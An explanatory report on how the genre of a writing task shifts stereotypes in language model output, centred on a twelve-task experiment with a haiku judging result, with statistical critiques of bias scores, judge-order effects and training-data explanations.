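# How the Genre of a Writing Task Changes the Stereotypes in Language Model Output

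## What it means for a stereotype to depend on the task

An instruction to a large language model usually names a kind of writing, such as a story, a poem, a biography or a household budget. The stereotypes in the output can change with the kind of writing, even when the people in it stay the same. In one informal test of recent commercial models, the models gave a fictional character called José an income of about $42,000 and one called Wei about $111,000, but when users with those names asked for help with a budget, the models used $4,000 a month for both. Readers could therefore disagree about whether the models are biased if some had seen only the stories and others only the budgets.

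Large differences between tasks also appear in bigger samples. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) tested eight models on 22 tasks in five languages and scored the direction of gender bias from −2 to +2. Average scores varied more across tasks (a standard deviation of 0.67) than across languages (0.50).

### Genre, task and identity cue

A genre is a recognised kind of writing with its own conventions. Scholars of rhetoric have for decades used the word broadly enough to include budgets and reference letters as well as haiku and short stories. Devitt (2000), in *Integrating Rhetorical and Literary Theories of Genre*, builds on Carolyn Miller's definition of genres as "typified rhetorical actions based in recurrent situations", which covers lab reports and business memos as easily as tragedies. On this view, conventions have practical functions. For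 example, a memo opens with its purpose because readers scan the first paragraph for it. Philosophers of art have no agreed definition of genre. Malone, in *The Ontology and Aesthetics of Genre*, sorts the candidates into four families (genres as sets of features, as functions, as traditions and as practices), but starts from the fairly uncontroversial premise that a good comedy and a good horror film have to meet different standards. This difference in standards becomes important when a model judges writing as well as producing it.

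Devitt also cites Jacques Derrida's claim that there is no text without a genre. If that is right, even a fill-in-the-blank test is a genre with its own conventions, and there is no neutral prompt that could reveal a model's "real" stereotypes.

The writing task is the instruction, which names a genre and usually a theme. A haiku about a mountain and a haiku about an office are two tasks in one genre, so a difference between tasks is not necessarily a difference between genres.

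An identity cue is whatever tells the model about a person's group, such as a stated label, a name or a style of writing. Different cues for the same group can change a model's answers in different ways. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, signalling the user's race or gender through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label. They measured how far each cue shifted the answers from those given without a cue. Under a single type of cue, the shifts for Black and White users were almost identical (a correlation of about 0.98). For a single group under different types of cue, the correlation fell to about 0.66, so the type of cue affected the shifts more than the group did. The answers in this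 experiment were a yes, a no or a number, so it is unclear how well the figures carry over to stories. Even so, if a study uses names in its stories and labels in its biographies, a difference in stereotypes between them could come from the cue rather than the genre.

### From association to stereotype

A trait, here, is any feature that a text gives a person: musical, poor, brave, good with children. An association exists when a trait appears more often with one identity than with another in a model's output. In symbols, the association in a given genre is

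P(trait | identity A, genre) − P(trait | identity B, genre)

where P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given". A single text cannot reveal either probability. Researchers estimate them by generating many texts and counting.

The subtraction matters because a trait can be strongly associated with a group without being common in it. In *The Natural Probability Theory of Stereotypes* (2024), the philosopher Jacob Stegenga argues that when people say stereotypes of the form "Gs are F", they can be expressing several different claims about probability. "Dogs give birth to live young" is true, although fewer than half of all dogs ever do so, because it means that dogs do this more often than some contrast group does. Likewise, a model can associate a group with music even if most of that group's characters never play an instrument.

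An association counts as a stereotype when it matches a generalised social belief about the group, and frequency alone cannot show this. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages, fixing one attribute of the main character each time and leaving the rest to the model. They used statistical tests to find pairs of attributes that occurred together unusually often, and 247 people then rated whether each pair reinforces a harmful stereotype. By a deliberately strict criterion, about 15% of the pairs did. These included the link between Jewish characters and financial professions, which 12 of the 23 models produced, but not the link between old age and retirement. All the raters lived in the UK, which limits how well their judgements apply to stories in languages such as Hindi or Arabic.

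### Three questions that look alike

Studies of stereotypes in generated text tend to address one of three questions, and readers can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

Some studies examine which traits a model gives to a particular identity. *StereoTales*, for example, fixes the identity and looks at what the model adds, so the quantity of interest is P(trait | identity, genre).

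Other studies measure which identity a model gives a character in a given role. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models an occupation and recorded whether the protagonist was a woman or a man. This measures P(identity | role, genre) rather than P(role | identity, genre), and Stegenga points out that equating a probability with its inverse is a fallacy.

Whether a stereotype appears to change with genre can depend on how it is measured. Suppose a model writes 1,000 stories in one genre, 100 with a protagonist from group A and 900 with one from group B, and makes 30% of the As and 10% of the Bs musical. Then 30 As and 90 Bs are musical, so three-quarters of the musical protagonists belong to B, even though As are three times as likely to be musical. Now suppose that in another genre each group supplies 500 protagonists and the rates stay the same. Then 150 As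 and 50 Bs are musical, so three-quarters of the musical protagonists belong to A. Comparing each group's share of the musical protagonists would suggest that the stereotype had reversed, although the rate within each group is the same in both genres.

Bias can also appear in whose version of a text a judge model prefers. A judge model is a language model that scores texts or chooses between them. Researchers collect texts that a model wrote under different identity prompts and record how often the judge picks each identity's version, which doesn't require counting traits. If the judge picks some identities' versions more often than others, the result is called affinity bias, and *Subtle Biases Need Subtler Measures* (2024) introduced a score for it. A judge could favour the haiku written under one identity prompt even when none of the poems contains a stereotype, or show no preference among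 poems that are full of them.

### The genre effect

The genre effect is the change in an association when only the genre of the task changes. Since an association is already a difference, the genre effect is a difference of differences:

[P(trait | A, genre 1) − P(trait | B, genre 1)] − [P(trait | A, genre 2) − P(trait | B, genre 2)]

In an invented example, a model writes stories and biographies about members of two groups, and some of the characters are musical.

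| Genre | Musical, group A | Musical, group B | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Biographies | 12% | 10% | 2 points |

The genre effect is 20 − 2 = 18 percentage points. Subtracting one genre's gap from the other's removes any change that a genre makes equally to both groups. For example, if 50% of group A and 30% of group B were musical in song lyrics, musical people would be far more common in lyrics than in stories, but the gap would still be 20 points, so the genre effect between lyrics and stories would be zero.

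This definition subtracts one rate from another, but some researchers divide them instead. Le Jeune and colleagues use a ratio called lift, which is the rate of an attribute among characters with a given identity divided by its rate among all characters. Suppose the biographies had made 3% of group A and 1% of group B musical. The gap would again be 2 points and the genre effect again 18. Yet A would be three times as likely as B to be musical in both genres, so that ratio would show no genre effect. Both measures are valid. The difference reflects how many stereotyped characters readers will meet, while the ratio reflects how unevenly the trait is spread across groups when it appears. This report uses the difference because it is easier to read, though it can make an association look weak when the trait is rare.

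### Measuring it

To isolate a genre effect, researchers need a controlled prompt family, which is a set of prompts that are identical except for the parts under study. The smallest family is a pair. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) compares bedtime stories for "my daughter" with bedtime stories for "my son", a change of one word that carries no information about what the child likes. Adding the same two prompts with "poem" in place of "bedtime story" makes a family of four, the minimum for a difference of differences. Le Jeune and colleagues crossed 79 attribute values with 36 scenarios to get 2,844 prompts in each language, but every prompt requests a story, so their design can reveal associations but not a genre effect.

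Even a careful change of genre also changes the wording of a prompt, and wording has its own effects. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, held 200 statements about social groups fixed and varied how they presented them to eight models. Across three equivalent phrasings of a question, a model's choice changed in 10.5% of cases. Some of that is noise, since the choice also changed in 6.3% of cases across three identical calls. The rest is a reason to use several phrasings for each genre, because with only one, an effect of phrasing can be mistaken for an effect of genre.

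Sampling usually adds further noise to generated stories. A model produces text one small piece at a time, normally drawing each piece at random from a set of weighted options, so the same prompt yields a different story on each run. This greatly limits what a small experiment can establish. With 50 texts for each of the four percentages in the invented example, the 95% margin of error on the 18-point genre effect is nearly 20 points either way, so the result is compatible with no effect. With 500 texts each, the margin shrinks to about 6 points. Fifty is a realistic number, since Feng and colleagues aimed for 50 outputs for each combination of model, language, task and occupation, though they then averaged over 18 occupations, which makes the estimate much less noisy.

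Their results also show why a single score needs careful interpretation. For each occupation, they subtracted the probability of the other gender from that of the stereotypical one. In English, the average score was between 0.5 and 0.8 when the models had to pick a gendered word from a fixed list. It dropped to between 0.1 and 0.4 in stories and to about zero in news reports. The first drop combines a change in the kind of writing with a change from forced choice to free text, so comparing stories with news is a cleaner test of genre. The English news reports were still heavily skewed toward women, with the share of female protagonists exceeding the share of male ones by more than 60 points. The score can be near zero despite such a skew because eight of the occupations were stereotypically female and ten male. A model that made every protagonist a woman would score (8 − 10)/18, or about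 −0.11. In Chinese, the scores for the three tasks largely overlapped, so a genre effect in one language is weak evidence of the same effect in another.

A genre effect could arise in either of the two broad stages of a model's training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, which differs by genre, and picks up regularities about which people appear in which kinds of writing. Post-training then shapes how the model answers and what it refuses, often by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. It may change answers to a budget request more than it changes fiction, so it could also produce a genre effect. Feng and colleagues note that post-training can suppress openly biased language, but that longer texts may still contain gender differences.

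### Two kinds of harm

Whether a measured genre effect matters depends on what the text is for. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) uses a now-standard distinction between representational and allocative harm. A system causes representational harm when it demeans groups, stereotypes them or fails to recognise that they exist. It causes allocative harm when it unfairly distributes resources such as credit or opportunities such as jobs. Some taxonomies, including the one in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), add quality-of-service harm, where a system works less well for some groups.

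Fiction mostly risks representational harm. A budget or salary recommendation can do allocative harm without any stereotyped sentences, by giving a lower figure. Reference letters can do both. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) reproduces a pair of generated letters for two 22-year-old students at the same university. The woman's letter praises her interpersonal skills and teamwork, while the man's calls him "a natural leader". One pair proves little about how often this happens, but a systematic difference of this kind would be a stereotype, and an applicant would lose a job if an employer acted on it.

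The claim that stereotypes in generated text lead to allocative harm needs its own evidence. Blodgett and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that 30 gave allocative harm as a motivation, but only four of the 146 proposed a technique that dealt with allocation. Researchers usually measured stereotypes and speculated about the effect on tasks such as filtering résumés. Measures of allocation have since become common in AI ethics generally, and *Measuring What Matters* (2025) counts 198 of them, compared with 104 for representational harm. Inferring allocative harm from generated text is still risky, because writing a story and making a hiring decision are different tasks, and a stereotype that appears in one may not appear in the other.

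## The twelve-task experiment and the haiku result

The haiku observation comes from a single paper, *Subtle Biases Need Subtler Measures*, which Abhishek Kumar, Sarfaroz Yunusov and Ali Emami presented at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in August 2024. They had three language models (GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Mixtral) write twelve kinds of short pieces under various identity prompts, and then had the same models pick the best pieces. One model, acting as judge, tended to pick the haiku from the "Asian" prompt. This is plausible, because haiku is a Japanese form, but the evidence is fairly weak, and newer models have long since replaced all three. The design is still worth describing in detail because it keeps the identities and themes the same while the genre changes, as a test for a genre effect must.

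### Tasks, themes and identities

Kumar and colleagues call their collection of prompts the Creativity-Oriented Generation Suite. It contains 12 tasks:

- very short story, short poem, haiku and song
- blog post, interview script and "dialogue duel", in which two people argue opposite sides
- trivia question, puzzle and invented game
- dance choreography and a plan for painting a picture

Every task uses the same 30 themes, three from each of ten topics. The themes include stars, rain, money, drones, witches and social media. A typical prompt is "Write a haiku about stars".

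The researchers group the eight identities into three axes: race (white, black and Asian), gender (man, woman and non-binary) and sexual orientation (straight and queer). Each of the 360 combinations of task and theme appears once without an identity and once with each of the eight, which makes 12 × 30 × 9 = 3,240 prompts. The default text is what a model writes when the prompt gives no identity.

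The identity cue starts with "You possess an inherent comprehension of being [identity group]", followed by an instruction not to centre or emphasise that theme. The identity therefore belongs to the imagined writer, not to a character. For example, the model has to describe mountains in a haiku as a queer writer would, without making the haiku about being queer.

The models often failed to hide the identity. Kumar and colleagues sort GPT-4's texts by whether the identity is undetectable to a reader, hinted at or stated outright, and give selected examples of each. Several haiku are among the texts that state it outright. One about stars from the "man" prompt ends with "man's dreams in light dance", and one about mountains from the "queer" prompt ends with "Nature's pride on show".

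Genre probably affects how much the identity in the prompt shows up in the output. A riddle has to describe its answer through clues, so anything in the prompt can become a clue. In GPT-4's riddles about a powerful ruler, the ruler from the "black" prompt says "My skin is not fair", and the one from the "Asian" prompt is "often associated with dragons". The dragons look like a stereotype, but a few selected examples can't show how often such stereotypes appear, or whether they are more common in riddles than in blog posts.

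The published materials also contain some errors. The template for the short poem asks for a dialogue duel, and the rubric for dance explains "flow and transitions" with a sentence about interview questions. The samples for the short poem task are poems, so the first error is probably just a printing error. Still, anyone repeating the study exactly would have to guess at some of the prompts.

### The representative bias score

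Representative bias concerns the default texts, which a model writes without any identity in the prompt. A default text about stars, for example, might be closer to what the model writes as a white person than to what it writes as a black or Asian person.

To measure closeness, the researchers turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a separate program computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If u is the embedding of the default text and v is the embedding of the text for one identity, the cosine distance between them is

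distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the two lists when treated as arrows in space. The distance is 0 when the arrows point the same way, and it grows as they diverge. The representative bias score is the standard deviation of the distances across the identities on one axis.

Suppose the distances from the default were 0.20 for white, 0.30 for black and 0.34 for Asian (invented numbers). Their mean is 0.28, and the distances differ from it by −0.08, 0.02 and 0.06. The squares of those differences average about 0.0035, and the score is the square root of that average, about 0.059.

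This score is useful because a shift that all the identities share doesn't affect it. The identity prompt is longer than the default prompt and describes a writer, so it would probably change the text whatever the identity was. If it moved all three texts equally far from the default, the standard deviation would be zero. But the score doesn't show which identity is closest to the default. Readers need the individual distances for that, because swapping the distances for white and Asian in the example would leave the score at 0.059.

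For all three models, the closest identities were white, straight and man. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the models implicitly treat these identities as normal. That may be right, but some of the effect could come from vocabulary. Suppose a model uses the word "queer" in a poem from the "queer" prompt, but ignores the "straight" prompt and writes about mountains as it would have anyway. The distance would then mostly reflect whether the text mentions the identity. It would still be interesting that the model treats being straight as something that needs no mention, but it wouldn't follow that the default texts otherwise reflect the experiences of straight people.

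The same problem makes it hard to compare genres using this score. One identity word makes up a much larger share of a haiku of about 13 words than of a blog post, so it should move the haiku's embedding further. Haiku could score higher simply because they are short.

### The affinity bias score

Affinity bias concerns the models as judges. For a given task and theme, the judge model receives the texts for one axis as numbered choices without identity labels, along with criteria for that kind of writing. It has to select one text and explain why. The affinity bias score is the standard deviation of each identity's share of the selections.

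In the paper's own example, a judge gives 70% of its selections to one identity, 20% to another and 10% to the third. The mean share is one third. The squared differences from the mean are about 0.134, 0.018 and 0.054, which average 0.069, and the square root is 0.262. Some other splits help to show what that number means:

| Shares of the three identities | Affinity bias score |
|---|---|
| 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 0 |
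| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.125 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 0.262 |
| 10%, 20%, 70% | 0.262 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.471 |

The third and fourth rows have the same score but different favourites, so this score doesn't show which identity is favoured either. Its maximum also depends on the number of identities, at 0.471 for three and 0.5 for two, so scores for sexual orientation and race are not quite comparable.

Even a fair judge would almost never score zero, because random variation makes the shares uneven and a standard deviation counts any unevenness as bias. A judge with no preference among three identities would score about 0.08 on average over the 30 selections in one task, and about 0.02 over the 360 selections from all 12 tasks. The score for a single task is therefore hard to interpret unless it is well above 0.08.

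### What the judges chose

The three judges had different preferences, which Kumar and colleagues call "bias fingerprints". GPT-4's favourites were white, man and straight, while LLaMA-2's were black, woman and queer. Preferences also varied by task. Besides the haiku result, the researchers highlight GPT-4's choices among very short stories, which they discuss in terms of racial identity and storytelling.

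One of the printed stories is about life and comes from the "black" prompt. Its hero, Malik, is born into a family of musicians, poets and storytellers, and his mother is a jazz singer. All three models and the human judges selected it. A story about rights from the "woman" prompt has a heroine who stands up for women's rights. All three models selected it, but the humans did not. Mixtral and the humans selected a story from the "Asian" prompt about a knight called Hiroshi, but GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 did not. In each story, the identity is fairly easy to guess from a name or the plot.

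The human judges had preferences too. On race, these were much like the models'. On gender, all but one judge leaned toward the "man" texts, and on sexual orientation they tended to prefer the "straight" ones. The models in this comparison more often chose the "queer" and "non-binary" texts, which doesn't fit well with GPT-4's preference for "man" and "straight". Perhaps a model's preferences change with the set of texts it judges, in which case "fingerprint" suggests more stability than they have.

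Agreement among the human judges was close to zero, meaning that they picked the same text hardly more often than if they had chosen at random. There is therefore no accepted right answer to compare the models' choices with. If people had broadly agreed on the best haiku and a model had kept choosing another, that would have been good evidence that something other than quality was influencing the model. The low agreement also suggests that many of the texts were about equally good, so small, irrelevant differences could have decided the outcome.

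### Does the haiku result hold up?

The haiku result is about judging haiku, not writing them. It is evidence of an affinity bias at most. It doesn't show which traits a model assigns to Asian people in a poem, or whether the model associates a request for a haiku with an Asian poet.

A judge could prefer the "Asian" haiku without being biased. The criteria for haiku are traditional structure, use of a kigo (a word that indicates the season), economy of language, depth of meaning, and imagery. The first two are conventions of the Japanese form. If a model follows them more closely when its prompt mentions being Asian, a judge that applied the criteria correctly would choose the "Asian" haiku more often, and any bias would be in how the haiku were written.

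The researchers print one set of three haiku about stars, and it doesn't support this explanation very well. All three follow the familiar English pattern of five, seven and five syllables, and none names a season, so the two traditional criteria give the judge little reason to prefer one. They differ most in imagery. The third mentions lanterns and silk and ends with "asia's stars whisper", so a judge could hardly miss which identity it came from. The judge might choose that poem because it associates Asia with haiku, or because it favours imagery such as lanterns. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, but asking the judge again with the identity words removed would have helped.

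The criteria also make genres hard to compare. Each task has its own list, and the one for interview scripts includes neutrality, which could count against a script that draws attention to an identity. Changing the task from haiku to interview therefore changes both the kind of text and the judge's instructions, and either could cause a difference in the judge's preferences.

#### Chance

Each of the task-level results for race rests on 30 selections, one per theme. If the judge has no preference, each identity should get about a third of them, with a standard error of

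√(1/3 × 2/3 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.086

About 95% of the time, then, a given identity's share would be between 0.17 and 0.50. The "Asian" haiku could win 15 of the 30 comparisons, 50% more than expected, without giving much reason to suspect anything but luck. But luck alone would produce 21 wins less than once in 20,000 tries. The appendix shows the shares as bars without printed values, so it is hard to check where a result falls in this range.

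The appendix also has many results to choose from. Three judges each assessed three writers on 12 tasks, which gives 3 × 3 × 12 = 108 task-level results for race. Even if no judge had any preference, one of the three identities would win more than half of the comparisons in about six of the 108. Nine of the results are for haiku. If these are independent, there is about a 16% chance that "Asian" would win more than half of the comparisons in at least one of them. That result is easy to notice and explain, whereas probably nobody would have built a theory on a chance preference for trivia questions from the "white" prompt.

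A consistent preference would be more convincing. If one judge favoured the "Asian" haiku of all three writers, the result would rest on 90 selections, and the range compatible with chance would narrow to about 24% to 43%. (This is slightly optimistic, because the three sets of haiku share the same themes.)

Showing a genre effect requires even stronger evidence, because it depends on the difference between two uncertain shares. Suppose "Asian" texts won 50% of 30 haiku comparisons and 30% of 30 very short story comparisons. The 95% margin of error on that 20-point difference would be about 24 percentage points, so the result would be compatible with no genre effect. A reliable test would need many more themes.

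#### The order of the choices

Judge models sometimes pick a text because of its position in the list, so researchers normally shuffle the choices or repeat each comparison in a different order. Kumar and colleagues don't report doing either. In the one judging prompt they print, the order seems to be white, black, Asian, because the second haiku ends with "ink on ebony" and the third mentions Asia. The paper lists the racial identities in the same order.

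This could matter a great deal for the fingerprints. The identities GPT-4 favours (white, man, straight) are the first that the paper lists on each axis, and those LLaMA-2 favours (black, woman, queer) are all second. If the order was fixed throughout, a judge that tends to choose the first text would produce the same results as one that prefers straight white men.

One printed prompt doesn't establish that the order was fixed, and the models' choice of "non-binary" texts in the comparison with humans doesn't fit a simple habit of picking the first option. But order bias could still be large enough to matter. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer it saw in 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini did so in 17, which is compatible with chance. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that order effects are strongest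 when the candidates are close in quality, as these texts may well have been.

It is less clear how the order of the texts would have biased the haiku result. If the "Asian" haiku always came third, a tendency to choose the first text would have worked against it, and the true preference could be stronger than it looks. A tendency to choose the last text could have produced the entire preference. Three texts have only six possible orders, so testing all of them would have resolved this with little extra work.

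### Replications and related tests

Nobody appears to have repeated the haiku test on current models. Researchers still study how people and models evaluate haiku, but for other purposes. *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026), for example, is about whether a human or an AI wrote the poem, not about the writer's identity.

The closest follow-up comes from two of the same researchers and a colleague. For *MirrorStories*, Yunusov, Sidat and Emami (2024) built a collection of 1,500 short stories about characters with a given name, age, gender, ethnicity and interest, and had GPT-4 rate them from 1 to 5. Stories with Norwegian and Japanese characters got higher ratings on every measure. This is weak evidence of a preference for Asian texts, because the collection covers 123 ethnic backgrounds, with about 12 stories for each, and some backgrounds would come out on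 top by luck. There is also no obvious theory that would explain why Norwegian and Japanese characters both rated highly.

The results for gender are more informative, because they seem to conflict with the earlier study. In the later study, GPT-4 gave stories about male characters lower ratings for quality and engagement, whereas in the twelve-task experiment its favourite gender was "man". Among other differences, GPT-4 rated stories one at a time in the later study, and its sample prompt includes an instruction to take on the character's identity first. Even so, the same laboratory found that the same model favoured men in one study and not in the other, so a preference found with one set-up is a poor guide to preferences in another.

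A cleaner way to test a judge is to keep the text the same and change only the author's label. Mirza, Huang and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *MALIBU Benchmark*. They gave GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 nearly identical answers to practical scenarios, such as planning a client's fitness programme, and said that people from different groups had written them. Both judges gave higher scores to answers labelled "female". GPT-4o mini scored answers labelled "Asian" relatively low on efficiency and accuracy, and DeepSeek-V3 scored them relatively low on creativity, so neither showed a general preference for Asian authors.

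If the haiku preference is real, it probably comes from the genre or the words of the poems rather than a general preference for Asian authors. A researcher could apply the same method to haiku by showing a judge one poem under several author labels, then doing the same with a story. The evidence from practical scenarios is only indirect, and the judges in this study discussed their scores with one another, which an ordinary judge model doesn't do.

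The largest recent test of identity cues in judging also did not use poetry. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5, yes-or-no questions about people in short biographical texts, changing only the name. With Asian names, 17 models were more likely to call the person intelligent and 15 to call them creative, but 18 were less likely to call them confident. The effects were small. On average, Asian names raised the rate of "yes" answers for intelligence by 4.3 percentage points and lowered it for confidence by 3.6.

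Törnberg then changed the dialect of a text from Standard American English to African American Vernacular English while keeping its content the same, and the share of "yes" answers to whether the text sounded professional fell by an average of 77 percentage points. So the models reacted much more to how a text was written than to a name inside it. This matters for the haiku experiment because the judge saw no labels and could infer an identity only from the poem's words. But professional tone is an extreme case, and there is no reason to expect nearly as large an effect for haiku.

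Törnberg's study also shows how to correct for running many statistical tests. The part about names involved 2,964 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 148 would have come out significant even if names had no effect. After a correction for the number of tests, 116 results were still significant. The 108 task-level results from the twelve-task experiment would need a similar correction before anyone could rely on any one of them.

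Newer models are not necessarily less biased than those of 2024. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) measures how strongly features such as name or ethnicity go with class, education, occupation and interests in the people that models invent. Of the 16 pairings it covers, GPT-4o had very high scores on one and low scores on two, while GPT-5 had very high scores on nine and low scores on none. Because the study tests writing rather than judging, it can't replace a new haiku experiment, but it means that a new experiment could find a stronger preference as easily as a weaker one.

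## How a genre brings identities with it from the training text

A model could connect haiku with Asian writers because so much of its training text about haiku is by or about Japanese poets. During pretraining, a model's predictions are much better if it recognizes what kind of document it is continuing. After "Once upon a time", for example, a princess is more likely to appear than a quarterly profit figure. When a user later asks for a haiku, the word "haiku" can have the same effect as the opening of a page of haiku, making whatever usually appears on such pages more likely.

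### A mixture of sources

One way to formalise this is to treat the output as a mixture over kinds of source text:

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | source) P(source | prompt)

P(source | prompt) is the weight the prompt gives one kind of source, and P(output | source) is how likely the output would be in text of that kind. The Σ adds up the product of the two over all sources.

Suppose a model has learned from three kinds of poetry, and the output we are interested in is a poem with a Japanese setting. All the numbers here are invented.

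| Kind of source | Share with a Japanese setting | Weight after "Write a poem" | Weight after "Write a haiku" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated Japanese haiku | 60% | 2% | 30% |
| Haiku by English-speaking hobbyists | 20% | 3% | 65% |
| Other English poetry | 1% | 95% | 5% |

For "poem", the sum is 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.03 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 3%. For "haiku", it is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.65 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 31%. Changing "poem" to "haiku" makes a Japanese setting about eleven times as likely, even though the share of Japanese settings within each source stays the same.

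An identity cue can also shift the weights. Suppose that adding "by a Canadian writer" doesn't change them, while adding "by a Japanese writer" changes them to 40%, 10% and 50% for the poem and to 60%, 38% and 2% for the haiku. Japanese settings then appear in about 27% of the Japanese writer's poems and 44% of the haiku. The gap between the two writers is 24 points for poems and 13 for haiku, because the word "haiku" makes Japanese settings more common even without the identity cue. A genre can therefore make a trait more common for everyone while weakening its association with an identity.

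The formula is a simplification because it assumes that the rest of the prompt makes no difference once the source is fixed. But a haiku about an office will presumably have fewer temples than a haiku about mountains. Adding the prompt to both terms would fix this, but the equation would then be true of any model, because it would just be a rule of probability. The interesting empirical claim is that models behave roughly as if they were mixing recognisable kinds of training text, although they don't contain a list of sources that anyone could look up.

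Developers also influence the weights by deciding how often each kind of text appears in training. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) reproduces the training mix that OpenAI published for its 2020 model GPT-3. Web pages linked from popular Reddit posts made up about 4% of the available text but 22% of the mix. Wikipedia made up less than 1% of the text but 3% of the mix, so the model trained on it more than three times, while it trained on less than half of the general web crawl. OpenAI has not released these figures for its newer models.

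### Writers, characters and plots

A genre can bring identities with it through the people who usually write it. Outsiders write most English text about Norway, for instance. Rettberg and Wigers suggest that a model trained mostly on American text would associate fjords with cruises and the film *Frozen*, while one trained on a local newspaper might associate them with ferries, bridges and fishing. They also cite research that found GPT-4 contained more information about popular novels by white American authors than by black American authors.

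According to research that Rettberg and Wigers cite, Wikipedia has fewer articles about women than one would expect from their careers, and those articles focus more on family than articles about men do. A model trained on these articles might make the subject of an encyclopaedia entry a man by default, and might say more about the subject's family when the prompt specifies a woman.

Plots and settings can favour an identity without anyone intending it. In a story set on a medieval battlefield, most of the soldiers will be male, whoever wrote it. Settings also favour certain professions, so a story about a fishing village needs characters who fish for a living.

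These influences can favor different identities. In the invented example, the hobbyists often set their haiku in Japan but aren't Japanese themselves. A developer who added more haiku by Japanese poets to the training text might change the viewpoint of a model's haiku without making their settings any less Japanese.

### Changing the books

This account can explain genre effects only if genres feature different identities, models learn those differences, and a genre word in a prompt brings them out. Experiments have shown that models learn associations from their training text. Researchers have mostly inferred from outputs that a genre word makes a model draw on text from that genre. The closest attempt to trace outputs back to documents, a study of repeated character names, doesn't support the simplest version of this idea.

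The most direct experiment on learning comes from Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*. They collected 593 bestselling novels from 1950 to 2019 and fine-tuned three models on each decade's books separately, producing 21 models. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of texts.

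The researchers then had each model complete sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is...". They collected 50 answers to each prompt and used GPT-4 to sort them by the group each answer mentioned. With the versions of Llama 3, the CEO was a woman in 8% of answers after training on books from the 1950s and in 22% after training on books from the 2010s. The share of men fell from 60% to 42%. When the prompt was about a woman's fiancé, the share of same-sex couples rose from 2% to 12%.

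Some of the individual trends are weak. With 50 answers per decade, the 14-point rise in female CEOs has a margin of error of almost 14 points either way. Answers that associate Islam with defacing a monument rose from 26% for the 1990s to 38% for the 2000s, which Madhusudan and colleagues link to the attacks of September 2001. But the margin of error for that rise is about 18 points, and the figure had risen more between the 1970s and the 1980s, from 18% to 36%. The researchers report consistent trends in the other two models, so chance is unlikely to explain everything.

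The results also don't always reflect what was in the books. After training on the 1950s novels, Llama 3 made a mathematician black in 28% of answers and white in 20%, but the bestsellers of the 1950s are very unlikely to have had more black mathematicians than white ones. Half of the answers didn't fall into any of the three racial groups in the results, so perhaps the model mentioned race mainly when a character wasn't white. The researchers also tried an older method that measures which words occur near each other, but they couldn't apply it to "CEO" in the 1950s books because the term didn't appear there. The answers about CEOs must therefore have come from what the books implied about other bosses, from the model's earlier training, or from both.

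The similarity between the three models after training on the same books is more persuasive. Averaged over the decades, a nurse was a woman in 73%, 69% and 72% of answers, and a CEO was a man in 47%, 50% and 53%. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from the books rather than the models' design. That seems right for these two roles, but less so for the top student in a physics class, who was a woman in 47% of answers from one model and 15% from another.

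In terms of the mixture, this experiment concerns P(output | source) and shows that changing the source can change the associations in the output. Every book was a novel, so it doesn't show that asking a general-purpose model for a novel makes it write like the novels in its training text. It also can't separate the influence of authors from that of characters, because the gap between the numbers of male and female authors narrowed over the same period.

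### The same prompts for people and a model

Another approach is to give people and a model the same writing task. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz, 2024) combines 272,600 short stories that Reddit users wrote from about 97,000 story ideas on a forum with 206,000 that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same ideas. Programs then identified the main character of each story, inferred words that describe the character, and scored those words on six scales, such as how positive, active or powerful they are.

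The table gives the average score of female protagonists minus that of male protagonists, in standard deviations. For example, the 0.14 in the appearance row means that the human-written stories associated women with appearance somewhat more than they did men.

| Scale | Human stories | GPT-3.5 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +0.05 | +0.13 |
| Active | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| In control | −0.06 | −0.08 |
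| Powerful | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Appearance | +0.14 | +0.20 |
| Intellect | −0.04 | −0.07 |

All six gaps have the same direction in both sets of stories and are larger in the model's, but they are small, and a reader would be unlikely to notice them in a single story. The two sets differ much more in overall tone. GPT-3.5's male protagonists, for instance, scored 0.77 higher for positivity than the human writers' did. So the model departed from the human stories by writing about more cheerful and powerful people, but it kept, and slightly widened, the differences between women and men.

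Because the story ideas were the same, different topics can't explain the similarity. But the similarity is still a correlation, and GPT-3.5 could have learned the same differences from novels, films or news. The comparison also covers only one genre.

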